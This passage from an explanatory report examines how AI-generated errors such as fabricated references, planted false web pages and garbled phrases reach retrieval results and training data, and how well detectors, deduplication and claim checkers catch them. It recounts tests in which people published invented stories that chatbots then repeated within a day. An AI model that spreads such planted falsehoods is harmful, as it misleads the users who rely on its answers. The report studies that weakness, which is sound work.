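| Domain | Flagged in early 2021 (%) | Flagged in 2026 (%) | Pages tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1 | 9.4 | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.4 | 0.8 | 669 |

Almost all the pages flagged in 2021 must be mistakes, since ChatGPT did not exist yet. The 2026 figure for .gov represents about five pages, so nearly all of them may be mistakes too.

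Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive and estimated that about 35 percent were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite counted only articles of at least 100 words. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), Graphite found that the AI-generated share rose to 48 percent within two years of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50 percent since about January 2025.

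### What detectors get wrong

A detector flags some human writing and misses some machine writing. If $s$ is the true share of machine-written pages, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{flagged share}=s\,d+(1-s)\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{d-f}.$$

With 10 percent flagged and $f$ at 1 percent, roughly the rate before ChatGPT, the true share of machine-written pages is 9.1 percent if the detector misses none of them and 11.4 percent if it misses a fifth. These errors hardly affect the overall estimate, but they matter more for individual pages. Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two programs agreed on 96 percent of them, largely because most pages are easy cases that neither program flags. Pew measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's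 kappa, which was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If both programs flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each confirmed only about 63 percent of the other's flags.

Both detectors come from the same company, so they may also share mistakes. Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors before choosing Pangram's commercial one. Binoculars, a rival, detected 11 percentage points less machine-written text when the text was wrapped in a web page's code. Pangram's detector classified every test passage of more than 50 words correctly, but a false birth year may reach the web in a single sentence, which is too short to classify reliably.

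Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not show whether the text is true. A chatbot may have translated an accurate article or corrected its grammar, and people publish falsehoods without a model's help. Dolezal and colleagues therefore tested whether factual errors became more common as machine-written text did. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims from each website, and 50 people searched for evidence about them. Across 33 monthly samples, the correlation between the share of refuted claims and the share of machine-written text was −0.19, which is not statistically significant.

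This is weak evidence that machine-written text is as accurate as human text. Each checker assessed claims from five articles, so the study covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. It also compared months rather than machine-written and human-written pages. A claim counted as an error only if the checker found evidence against it, so an invented detail about an obscure person would usually be marked "not enough evidence".

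### Invented references that get published

References in scientific papers provide much better evidence that hallucinations survive publication, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles were missing even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

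Human checks removed relatively few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references mixed in with real ones, so it is hard to remove the invented ones by rejecting bad papers.

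The total number of fabricated references is uncertain. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in medical and biological papers from PubMed Central and identified 4,046 as fabricated, according to The Decoder. At the end of 2025, their rate was 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013 percent of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27 percent for the same archive in August 2025, about 20 times as high. Differences in method could explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases before counting, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the precision of their system as 91 percent. This means that few of the flagged references were real, but it doesn't show how many fabricated ones the system missed.

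Not every untraceable reference comes from a chatbot. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants, and that 30 references in 14 papers were hallucinated.

An invented reference can also get its own entry in Google Scholar. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper and tries to match them to works already in its index. When it finds no match, it may create a stub entry from the reference alone, which is useful for real works that exist only in print. The entry can then accumulate citations. Tay examined a non-existent paper with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the error may have started with a person who merged two real titles or copied a reference carelessly.

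Such entries make the spread harder to measure. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from Google Scholar and three other databases. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it. Both methods would therefore miss the fabricated references that had spread furthest.

### False pages that chatbots retrieve

In September 2025, Lily Ray, who works on search engines, asked the AI search service Perplexity for news in her field. Perplexity described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" by Google, she writes in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*. No such update had happened, and Google had not named its core updates in years. Perplexity cited posts from two marketing agency blogs, and Ray judged both posts to be AI-generated. Months later, ChatGPT and two of Google's AI search products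 still confidently described the update's effects.

The citations show that the answers drew on retrieved web pages. Ray's explanation that automated sites copied the invented story from one another is plausible, but she calls it a working theory, and nobody has identified the first post. Her later tests don't show whether any model had learned the story in training, because that would require asking with web search turned off. She reports that one model seemed to recognize that the update was fictitious when she questioned it further. This suggests that the falsehood came from the retrieved pages, although chatbots also sometimes change their answers when challenged.

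In January 2026, Ray planted a falsehood herself by publishing an AI-generated article about another fictitious update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the story. They also connected the pizza to a real problem Google had with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but with the caveat that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after learning that other sites were automatically republishing it.

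The BBC journalist Thomas Germain got a similar result from a site with little traffic, where he ranked himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated this within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not. A later article in Search Engine Journal points out that nobody had retrained the models in the meantime. These two tests are the clearest evidence for retrieval, because the experimenters knew when and where the falsehood began. In both tests, no other page had a competing answer, and Google blames such gaps for the poor results.

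A third case is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025. It opened with 885,279 articles that xAI's model Grok had generated or rewritten, with some copied from Wikipedia. Its entry on the singer Feist gave May 2021 as the date of her father's death and cited an article from 2017. In January 2026, the Guardian tested ChatGPT's model GPT-5.2 and found that it used Grokipedia as a source on an Iranian telecommunications company and on the historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. The News International's *ChatGPT model GPT-5.2 draws on Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times and that Claude had also cited it on petroleum production and Scottish ales.

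OpenAI replied that the model searches a broad range of public sources, which again points to retrieval. Many of Grokipedia's statements are presumably true, so citing it is not an error in itself. A citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited page. In an analysis that the New York Times commissioned, 56 percent of the correct answers from AI Overviews linked to sources that did not fully support them.

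Retrieval can also make an invented reference look real. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the non-existent paper with 43 citations, it responded that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, depending on the prompt. Some academic search tools avoid inventing references by having the model write only an identifier for a retrieved document. An ordinary program then checks the identifier against the database and inserts the full reference. This works because the database, unlike the open web, contains a known set of documents.

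A false claim that a chatbot retrieves from the web can still end up in training data. A user may publish the chatbot's answer, and a later crawl may collect it. A developer may also use a model with web search as a teacher, in which case the claim reaches the student through the teacher's answers.

### A nonsense phrase that models learned

"Vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist, is the best-documented case of a web error that models picked up in training. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two papers from the 1950s, printed in two columns. When someone digitized them, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate mistake in translating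 "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

A Russian chemist drew attention to the phrase in November 2022, after finding it in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Elsevier at first defended its use in another paper as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about bacterial cellulose. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

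To find out whether models had learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* notes that many companies train on Common Crawl because it is free, which could explain why models from different developers produce the phrase.

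The continuations are good evidence that the phrase was in the models' training data, since GPT-3 had no web search and the phrase is too odd for several models to produce independently. They are weaker evidence that the models treat the technique as real, because a model that has memorized a badly scanned page will complete a snippet of it with the same error and might still say, when asked, that the technique doesn't exist. The comparison with GPT-2 is also less decisive than it seems, because GPT-3 is far larger and could have memorized a rare phrase that was in GPT-2's training data but that GPT-2 didn't retain.

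Scanning software and a translation mistake produced the error, and GPT-3 learned it before ChatGPT existed. The case therefore demonstrates that a model can learn false text from a page, but not that a model's hallucination can reach the page. Models may since have helped to spread the phrase by inserting it into new papers, but the fraudulent companies that sell ready-made papers also copy text from one another, and a count of papers can't separate the two causes.

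No one has tested whether later models learn invented references from text on the web. Zhao and colleagues argue that they will, because developers train on the same open-access papers that contain today's fabrications. Tay doubts that such errors influence models much, since each one makes up a tiny fraction of the training text. But that fraction is a poor measure of influence, because hardly any accurate text contradicts a reference to a non-existent paper. Tay suggests checking whether models produce known invented references more often than their frequency in the literature would predict. Running this test with web search off would isolate the effect of training.

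### Why copies look like confirmation

Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* gives the example of a gadget review. A website tests the gadget, an AI system summarizes the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide. A chatbot that searches for the gadget finds several sites that agree, but only one of them tested it.

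The extra pages would be strong evidence if their writers had worked independently. Suppose that a reader gives 1952 a 10 percent chance of being Marrant's birth year, and that a page is nine times as likely to state 1952 if it is right as if it is wrong. After reading $n$ independent pages that all give 1952,

$$\text{odds that 1952 is right}=\frac{1}{9}\times 9^{\,n}.$$

One page that gives 1952 raises the chance that it is correct to 50 percent, and three raise it to about 99 percent. But if two of the three pages copied the first, they would give 1952 whether or not it was true, so the chance should stay at 50 percent. Rewording makes the copying harder to notice, and each rewrite may add details that make the pages look even more independent.

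Ordinary training makes no such adjustment for copying, so three copies push the student towards 1952 about three times as often as one.

### What filters and deduplication remove

*Deduplication* means removing repeated text from a training corpus. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, a developer can break each page into short overlapping sequences of words and compare the resulting sets, $A$ and $B$:

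$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If the similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, the developer keeps only one of the pages. This works well against sites that republish an article word for word, as some did with Ray's.

Deduplication catches far fewer reworded copies. The sentences "Ilse Marrant was born in 1952 and studied the silt of the Orlen" and "Marrant, born in 1952, studied silt in the Orlen" make the same false claim. But of the 17 different three-word sequences in them, they share only "born in 1952", a similarity of 0.06, so both would stay in the corpus.

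The method can also treat a true page and a false one as duplicates. If two 500-word biographies are identical except that one gives 1947 and the other 1952, their similarity is about 0.99. The developer will keep one of them, and the comparison doesn't show which is correct.

Deduplication can even increase the share of text that gets a fact wrong. Suppose 30 sites carry the same encyclopedia entry with the correct year, and 10 sites carry differently worded biographies with the wrong year. Before deduplication, a quarter of the pages are wrong. Afterwards, one correct page remains alongside 10 wrong ones, so 91 percent are wrong. Chatbots make this more likely because they can easily reword a page.

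Filters that select pages by other features have similar limits. Snoswell and colleagues point out that blocking a known phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy" also removes the articles that explain why it is nonsense. Blocking phrases also misses errors that nobody has discovered. Removing every page that a detector flags as machine-written would discard accurate translations and summaries along with fabricated text. It would also keep a page on which a person had copied a chatbot's false date into their own sentence. Keeping only .edu and .gov pages would exclude most machine-written text, but also most of the web, possibly including every page that mentions Marrant.

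A developer could instead train only on pages crawled before ChatGPT's release. This would exclude nearly all chatbot hallucinations, but also everything people have written since. It would not exclude errors that were already on the web, such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

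## What claim-by-claim checking of generated data catches and misses

A developer can check each claim in a text, such as the birth year a biography gives for Ilse Marrant. Deduplication and detectors can't be used to identify which of two biographies has the correct year, because they rely on a page's wording. Checking claims is most practical for text that a teacher has just generated, because the developer can remove a false year before any student trains on it.

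### From a text to a list of verdicts

The usual procedure comes from *FActScore* (2023), which introduced it for grading long answers from language models. A model splits the text into atomic claims, and a checker judges whether a chosen reference source, such as Wikipedia, supports each one. For a text $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$ and a reference source $C$, the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C].$$

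Suppose a developer checks a teacher's text about Marrant against an encyclopedia article.

| Claim in the teacher's text | What the article says |
|---|---|
| Marrant was a hydrologist | The same |
| She was born in 1952 | She was born in 1947 |
| She measured the silt in the Orlen | The same |
| Engineers used her figures to site two dams | The same |
| She advised the Danish government | Nothing |

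The text scores 60 percent because the claim about Denmark counts against it. The precision measure used for SYNTH would leave that claim out and give 75 percent. Since neither measure penalizes omissions, a teacher can raise its score by writing less.

The developer then has to decide what to do with the two claims that failed. Deleting them is simplest, though another model must then join the remaining claims into readable text. Repairing them works only where the evidence contains the right answer, as it does for the birth year. A third option is to keep the text but reduce a doubtful claim's influence, by giving each token a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1 in the loss:

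$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t w_t\,\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

With a weight of 0.2 on "1952", training pushes the student towards the false year a fifth as hard.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the assumptions behind it: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The last assumption nearly holds for an encyclopedia, but not for the open web. If some pages date an event to 1947 and others to 1952, the verdict depends on which pages a search returns. The fictitious Google update that Perplexity described would probably have passed a check against web pages, since more than one site reported it.

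### How often checkers are wrong

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to speed up VeriScore, a checker that ignores opinions and advice and looks for evidence with Google. For an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims, which takes about 100 seconds in total.

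The replacement searches once per sentence instead of once per claim. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model then reads the response and all the search results together, and lists the claims with a verdict on each. The average time fell from 104 to 23 seconds, a speedup of about 4.5 times, although the paper reports 6.6.

This faster checker is itself a student model, trained on VeriScore's verdicts on about 9,000 responses, and Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned VeriScore's mistakes too. When they scored a dozen language models with both checkers, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 across models and 0.80 across single responses. Agreement on single claims was lower. The faster checker gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66 percent of claims, gave a different one on about 18 percent, and missed 15 percent altogether. Mistakes about single claims can cancel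 out in a ranking of models, but a filter acts on each verdict, including the wrong ones.

To measure the checker's accuracy directly, one of the researchers reviewed its verdicts on 401 claims from 21 responses by hand. The verdict was wrong for 8.5 percent of the claims. About three-quarters of these errors accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support, often because the evidence concerned something similar in another place or period. The checker also overlooked claims in about 29 percent of the responses, and in half of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. An overlooked claim stays in the text if the developer only deletes rejected claims from the original, but it disappears, whether true or false, if the developer rebuilds the text from approved claims.

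Splitting a text into claims can also change its meaning. One response said that travellers in a rainforest face unpredictable weather, which can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, then judged it unsupported. A filter would have removed a true statement because of a splitting error.

A larger checker isn't necessarily much more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several checkers on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, judged 83.1 percent of the claims correctly, and GPT-4o judged 84.3 percent correctly. Calling every claim true would have been correct 57.4 percent of the time.

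### Which errors are left

Suppose a teacher model writes 100,000 claims and 10 percent are false. A checker catches 80 percent of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true ones. That leaves 2,000 false claims among the 87,500 that remain, or 2.3 percent.

These rates are invented but close to what the hand-checked sample suggests. If the faster checker rejected 41 percent of the claims in that sample, as VeriScore did in the larger dataset the sample came from, it caught about 86 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 4 percent of the supported ones.

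The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any false claim. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a checker that relies on its own knowledge may accept some of the teacher's errors every time. Suppose the checker shares half of the teacher's errors and catches none of those, but still catches 80 percent of the rest.

| | True claims left | False claims left | False share (%) | Share of false claims that the checker also believes (%) |
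|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Filter, no shared beliefs | 85,500 | 2,000 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Filter, half of false beliefs shared | 85,500 | 6,000 | 6.6 | 83 |

The first row describes the same text as the last, before filtering. In general, if a share $x$ of the claims is false, the checker shares a fraction $h$ of those errors, catches a fraction $c$ of the others and rejects a fraction $r$ of true claims, then

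$$\text{false share left}=\frac{x\,[h+(1-h)(1-c)]}{x\,[h+(1-h)(1-c)]+(1-x)(1-r)}.$$

When the two models share half of the false beliefs, filtering removes four in ten of the errors, but five in six of the remaining errors are ones that both models make. Filtering can thus turn a mix of random and systematic errors into mostly systematic ones, which a student is less able to correct. Running the same checker again won't reveal this, because it will accept the shared errors again.

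A checker that shares the teacher's error can also remove correct texts. Suppose a teacher writes 100 texts about Marrant, of which 45 correctly give 1947, 30 give 1952 and 25 give various other years. A student that learned these frequencies and gave its most likely answer would answer 1947. A checker that treats 1952 as correct accepts all 30 of those texts and rejects 80 percent of the others. This leaves 9 texts with 1947, 30 with 1952 and 5 with other years, so the student will answer 1952 instead. A checker that checks against a reliable article would not cause this reversal.

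### Models that judge their own answers

The teacher and the checker should share the most beliefs when they are the same model. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) studied this arrangement with Qwen3 models on maths, science and programming questions. Each model wrote up to eight solutions to a question, judged them without access to documents or correct answers, and then trained on solutions it had accepted.

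The judging has three stages. In the first, the model guesses the question from the solution alone and compares its guess with the real question, which exposes solutions that answer a different question. In the second, it looks for false facts, miscalculations and faulty logic. The prompt for this stage requires strictness about clear errors but also includes the instruction "When unsure, lean toward accepting statements". In the third, the model works out its own solution and accepts the original only if it is at least 95 percent correct. In the strictest version, the model repeats every stage five times and rejects the solution if it answers "no" even once.

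Leaning towards acceptance is risky for arbitrary facts. A model with only a vague idea of Marrant's birth year would accept 1952. The third stage offers little protection because the model can redo a calculation but can check a birth year only against the same memory that produced the error.

Repeated votes don't solve this either. In the example with half of the false beliefs shared, suppose the checker votes five times, the votes are independent, and a claim must pass all five. The votes remove almost all of the unshared errors but none of the 5,000 shared ones. They also reduce the number of true claims to about 69,600, since each has a 77 percent chance of passing all five. False claims then make up 6.7 percent of the remaining data, slightly more than after a single vote.

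Filtering did help on the reasoning tasks that Lee and Liang tested. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on two benchmarks in each subject.

| Training data | Maths (%) | Science (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 49.3 | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Its own solutions, unfiltered | 51.7 | 32.9 | 39.7 |
| Its own solutions, filtered in three stages | 57.7 | 35.2 | 45.5 |

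Unfiltered solutions lowered the score only in programming. The filtered results come from the version with eight solutions per question and five votes. The benefit of extra votes was uneven. In science, also with eight solutions, filtering with three votes gave an average of 32.4 percent, slightly lower than without a filter.

A simpler judge, which checked only whether the solution was correct, raised the maths average to 54.2 percent. The three-stage check added another 3.5 points but used 20 calls per solution instead of five. Lee and Liang did not test the check with only the factuality stage removed, so that stage's contribution is unknown. Their benchmarks also mostly test reasoning, and a filter that improves proofs might not reduce errors in facts such as birth years.

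### Filtering by what the model believes

Filtering claims by a model's own judgement can still work better than checking them against documents, even when it lets more unsupported claims through. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found this with three models of about 7 billion parameters, each acting as its own teacher. Each model wrote ten texts about every subject in a training set of people, fictional plots or medical terms. The researchers split the texts into claims and filtered them in two ways, one using the model's own judgement and the other using documents.

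The document filter kept a claim if MiniCheck found support for it in a reference text, usually the subject's Wikipedia page. The internal filter used a truth probe on the model's internal activity. Another model merged the surviving claims into a paragraph. If no claims survived, a refusal replaced the paragraph. After training on the results, each model wrote about subjects outside the training set, and MiniCheck measured how many of its claims the reference texts supported.

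By definition, all claims that passed the document filter were supported. The first column of figures shows how many were supported after the internal filter.

| Subject and model | Training claims supported, internal filter (%) | Student's claims supported, document filter (%) | Student's claims supported, internal filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Mistral | 85.6 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| People, Gemma | 85.1 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
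| People, Llama 2 | 79.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 84.2 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 63.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 79.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms, Gemma | 76.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 75.5 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The internal filter produced the more factual student in all nine comparisons, though one difference was negligible. Training on the reference texts themselves worked worse still, lowering Llama 2's score on plots from 47.4 percent before training to 25.8 percent, even though they were accurate.

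The paper's explanation is that the reference texts contain many unfamiliar facts, which may teach the model to answer without the relevant knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' results with short answers had suggested this effect. The internal filter's advantage was generally greatest for subjects that seldom appear in web text, which supports the explanation. But the experiment doesn't rule out the interference that Kaplan and colleagues described.

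Length could also have explained the results, because the internal filter removed more claims and a text's length affects its accuracy. The researchers therefore kept the same number of claims in every version of each training text, choosing those that the filter rated highest, and made another version with the same number chosen at random. In Mistral's biographies, 29.6 percent of claims were supported before any training, 53.4 percent after training with random claims, 69.5 percent with the document filter and 76.6 percent with the internal filter. Training with random claims therefore produced about half of the improvement seen with the internal filter, and the rest depended on which claims the filter kept.

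Two filters can keep the same number of claims but differ in how informative those claims are. For George Washington, only the internal filter accepted the claim that his mother remarried, and only the document filter accepted the claim that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. Claims that passed the internal filter were shorter on average for every model and subject, so part of that filter's advantage may come from teaching the student to be vague. One trained model wrote that a physicist "was born and is known for his work", which contains little that could be wrong.

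On TriviaQA, a test with short answers, the document filter did slightly better. For Mistral the scores were 72.9 percent against 71.0, and for Llama 2 they were 65.8 against 64.8. This fits the suspicion about vagueness, since a student can't become vaguer when the question calls for a single name or date, but the differences are small.

The two filters are also more similar than they sound, because the internal filter's probe was trained on MiniCheck's document-based verdicts on other subjects. MiniCheck was then used to evaluate the students as well. Some of the "unsupported" claims in the training data were probably true, since a Wikipedia page doesn't contain everything a model may have been trained on.

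The students probably learned a habit, since the test subjects were not in the training data. Mistral's score on plots rose from 13.6 to 59.7 percent after training on internally filtered biographies, which contain no plots. It seems to have learned which claims to leave out. If the student and teacher are different models, the developer would presumably need to probe the student, because the student may never have learned a fact the teacher learned well.

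### What a filter throws away

The students became more accurate but wrote less. Before training, Mistral's biographies contained about 63 claims each, of which roughly 19 were supported. After training with the internal filter, they contained about 10.5, of which roughly 8 were supported, and the model refused to write 29 percent of the biographies. Unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2 or 3 per biography, but supported claims also fell by more than half.

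Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to avoid deleting the same details from every example. They had a Mistral model write biographies of 500 people and rate its confidence in each claim. They then removed claims, starting with the least confident, until Wikipedia supported a target share of those that remained. They repeated this for ten targets from 10 to 100 percent and trained the model on all the versions, stating each version's target in the prompt. The versions with lower targets were fuller and could keep doubtful details.

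In tests on 183 other people, the original model never wrote a biography with every claim supported, even when told to include only what it was fully confident of. The trained model did so 23.6 percent of the time. When the target was 80 percent of claims supported, the trained model succeeded only 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.8 percent for the original model. A fully supported biography also meets the 80 percent target, so the trained model evidently became much more careful only under the full-confidence instruction.

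Rare facts are the most likely to be filtered out, because evidence for them is hardest to find. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 claims about obscure people, of which 700 are true, and a search supports 40 percent of the true claims and contradicts 40 percent of the false ones. If the developer keeps only supported claims, 280 remain, all true, but 420 true claims are lost. If the developer deletes only contradicted claims, all 700 true claims remain, along with 180 false ones, so about 20 percent of the remaining claims are false. Some checkers, such as VeriScore, label both contradicted and unsettled claims "unsupported", so a developer can't use their labels to delete only the contradicted ones.

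The internal filter has the same weakness, since a model is least sure about what it has rarely read. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that a model might learn to refuse more often for groups of people it knows less about. It also notes that the method can't teach a model about a field it knows nothing about. This matters more in pretraining, when the student has little knowledge to check claims against and the purpose is to teach it unfamiliar facts. A filter that kept only familiar claims would remove much of what the student could learn. Both this experiment and Gong and colleagues' trained models that had already finished pretraining, so their results may not apply to pretraining itself.

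Merging filtered claims back into paragraphs adds errors. In paragraphs made only from claims that had passed the document filter, MiniCheck classified 94.4 percent of the claims in Mistral's paragraphs and 92.7 percent in Llama 2's as supported. The researchers examined 20 of the paragraphs with errors and attributed the errors in five to the merging step. Mistakes in splitting or checking the text presumably caused most of the others.

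The price of checking claims depends on where the evidence comes from. Rajendhran and colleagues estimate search fees of about 1.7 cents per response for VeriScore and 1.1 cents for their own checker. A dataset the size of FinePhrase (486 billion tokens) would hold about 1.4 billion texts of 350 tokens each, and searching for evidence on all of them would cost around $15 million with the cheaper checker, before computing costs. If a teacher wrote each text from a known document, the developer can check it against that document and pay no search fees. Checking a random sample of 1,000 texts would cost about $10 in search fees, which is enough to estimate how often the teacher is wrong but would leave nearly all of the teacher's errors in the data.
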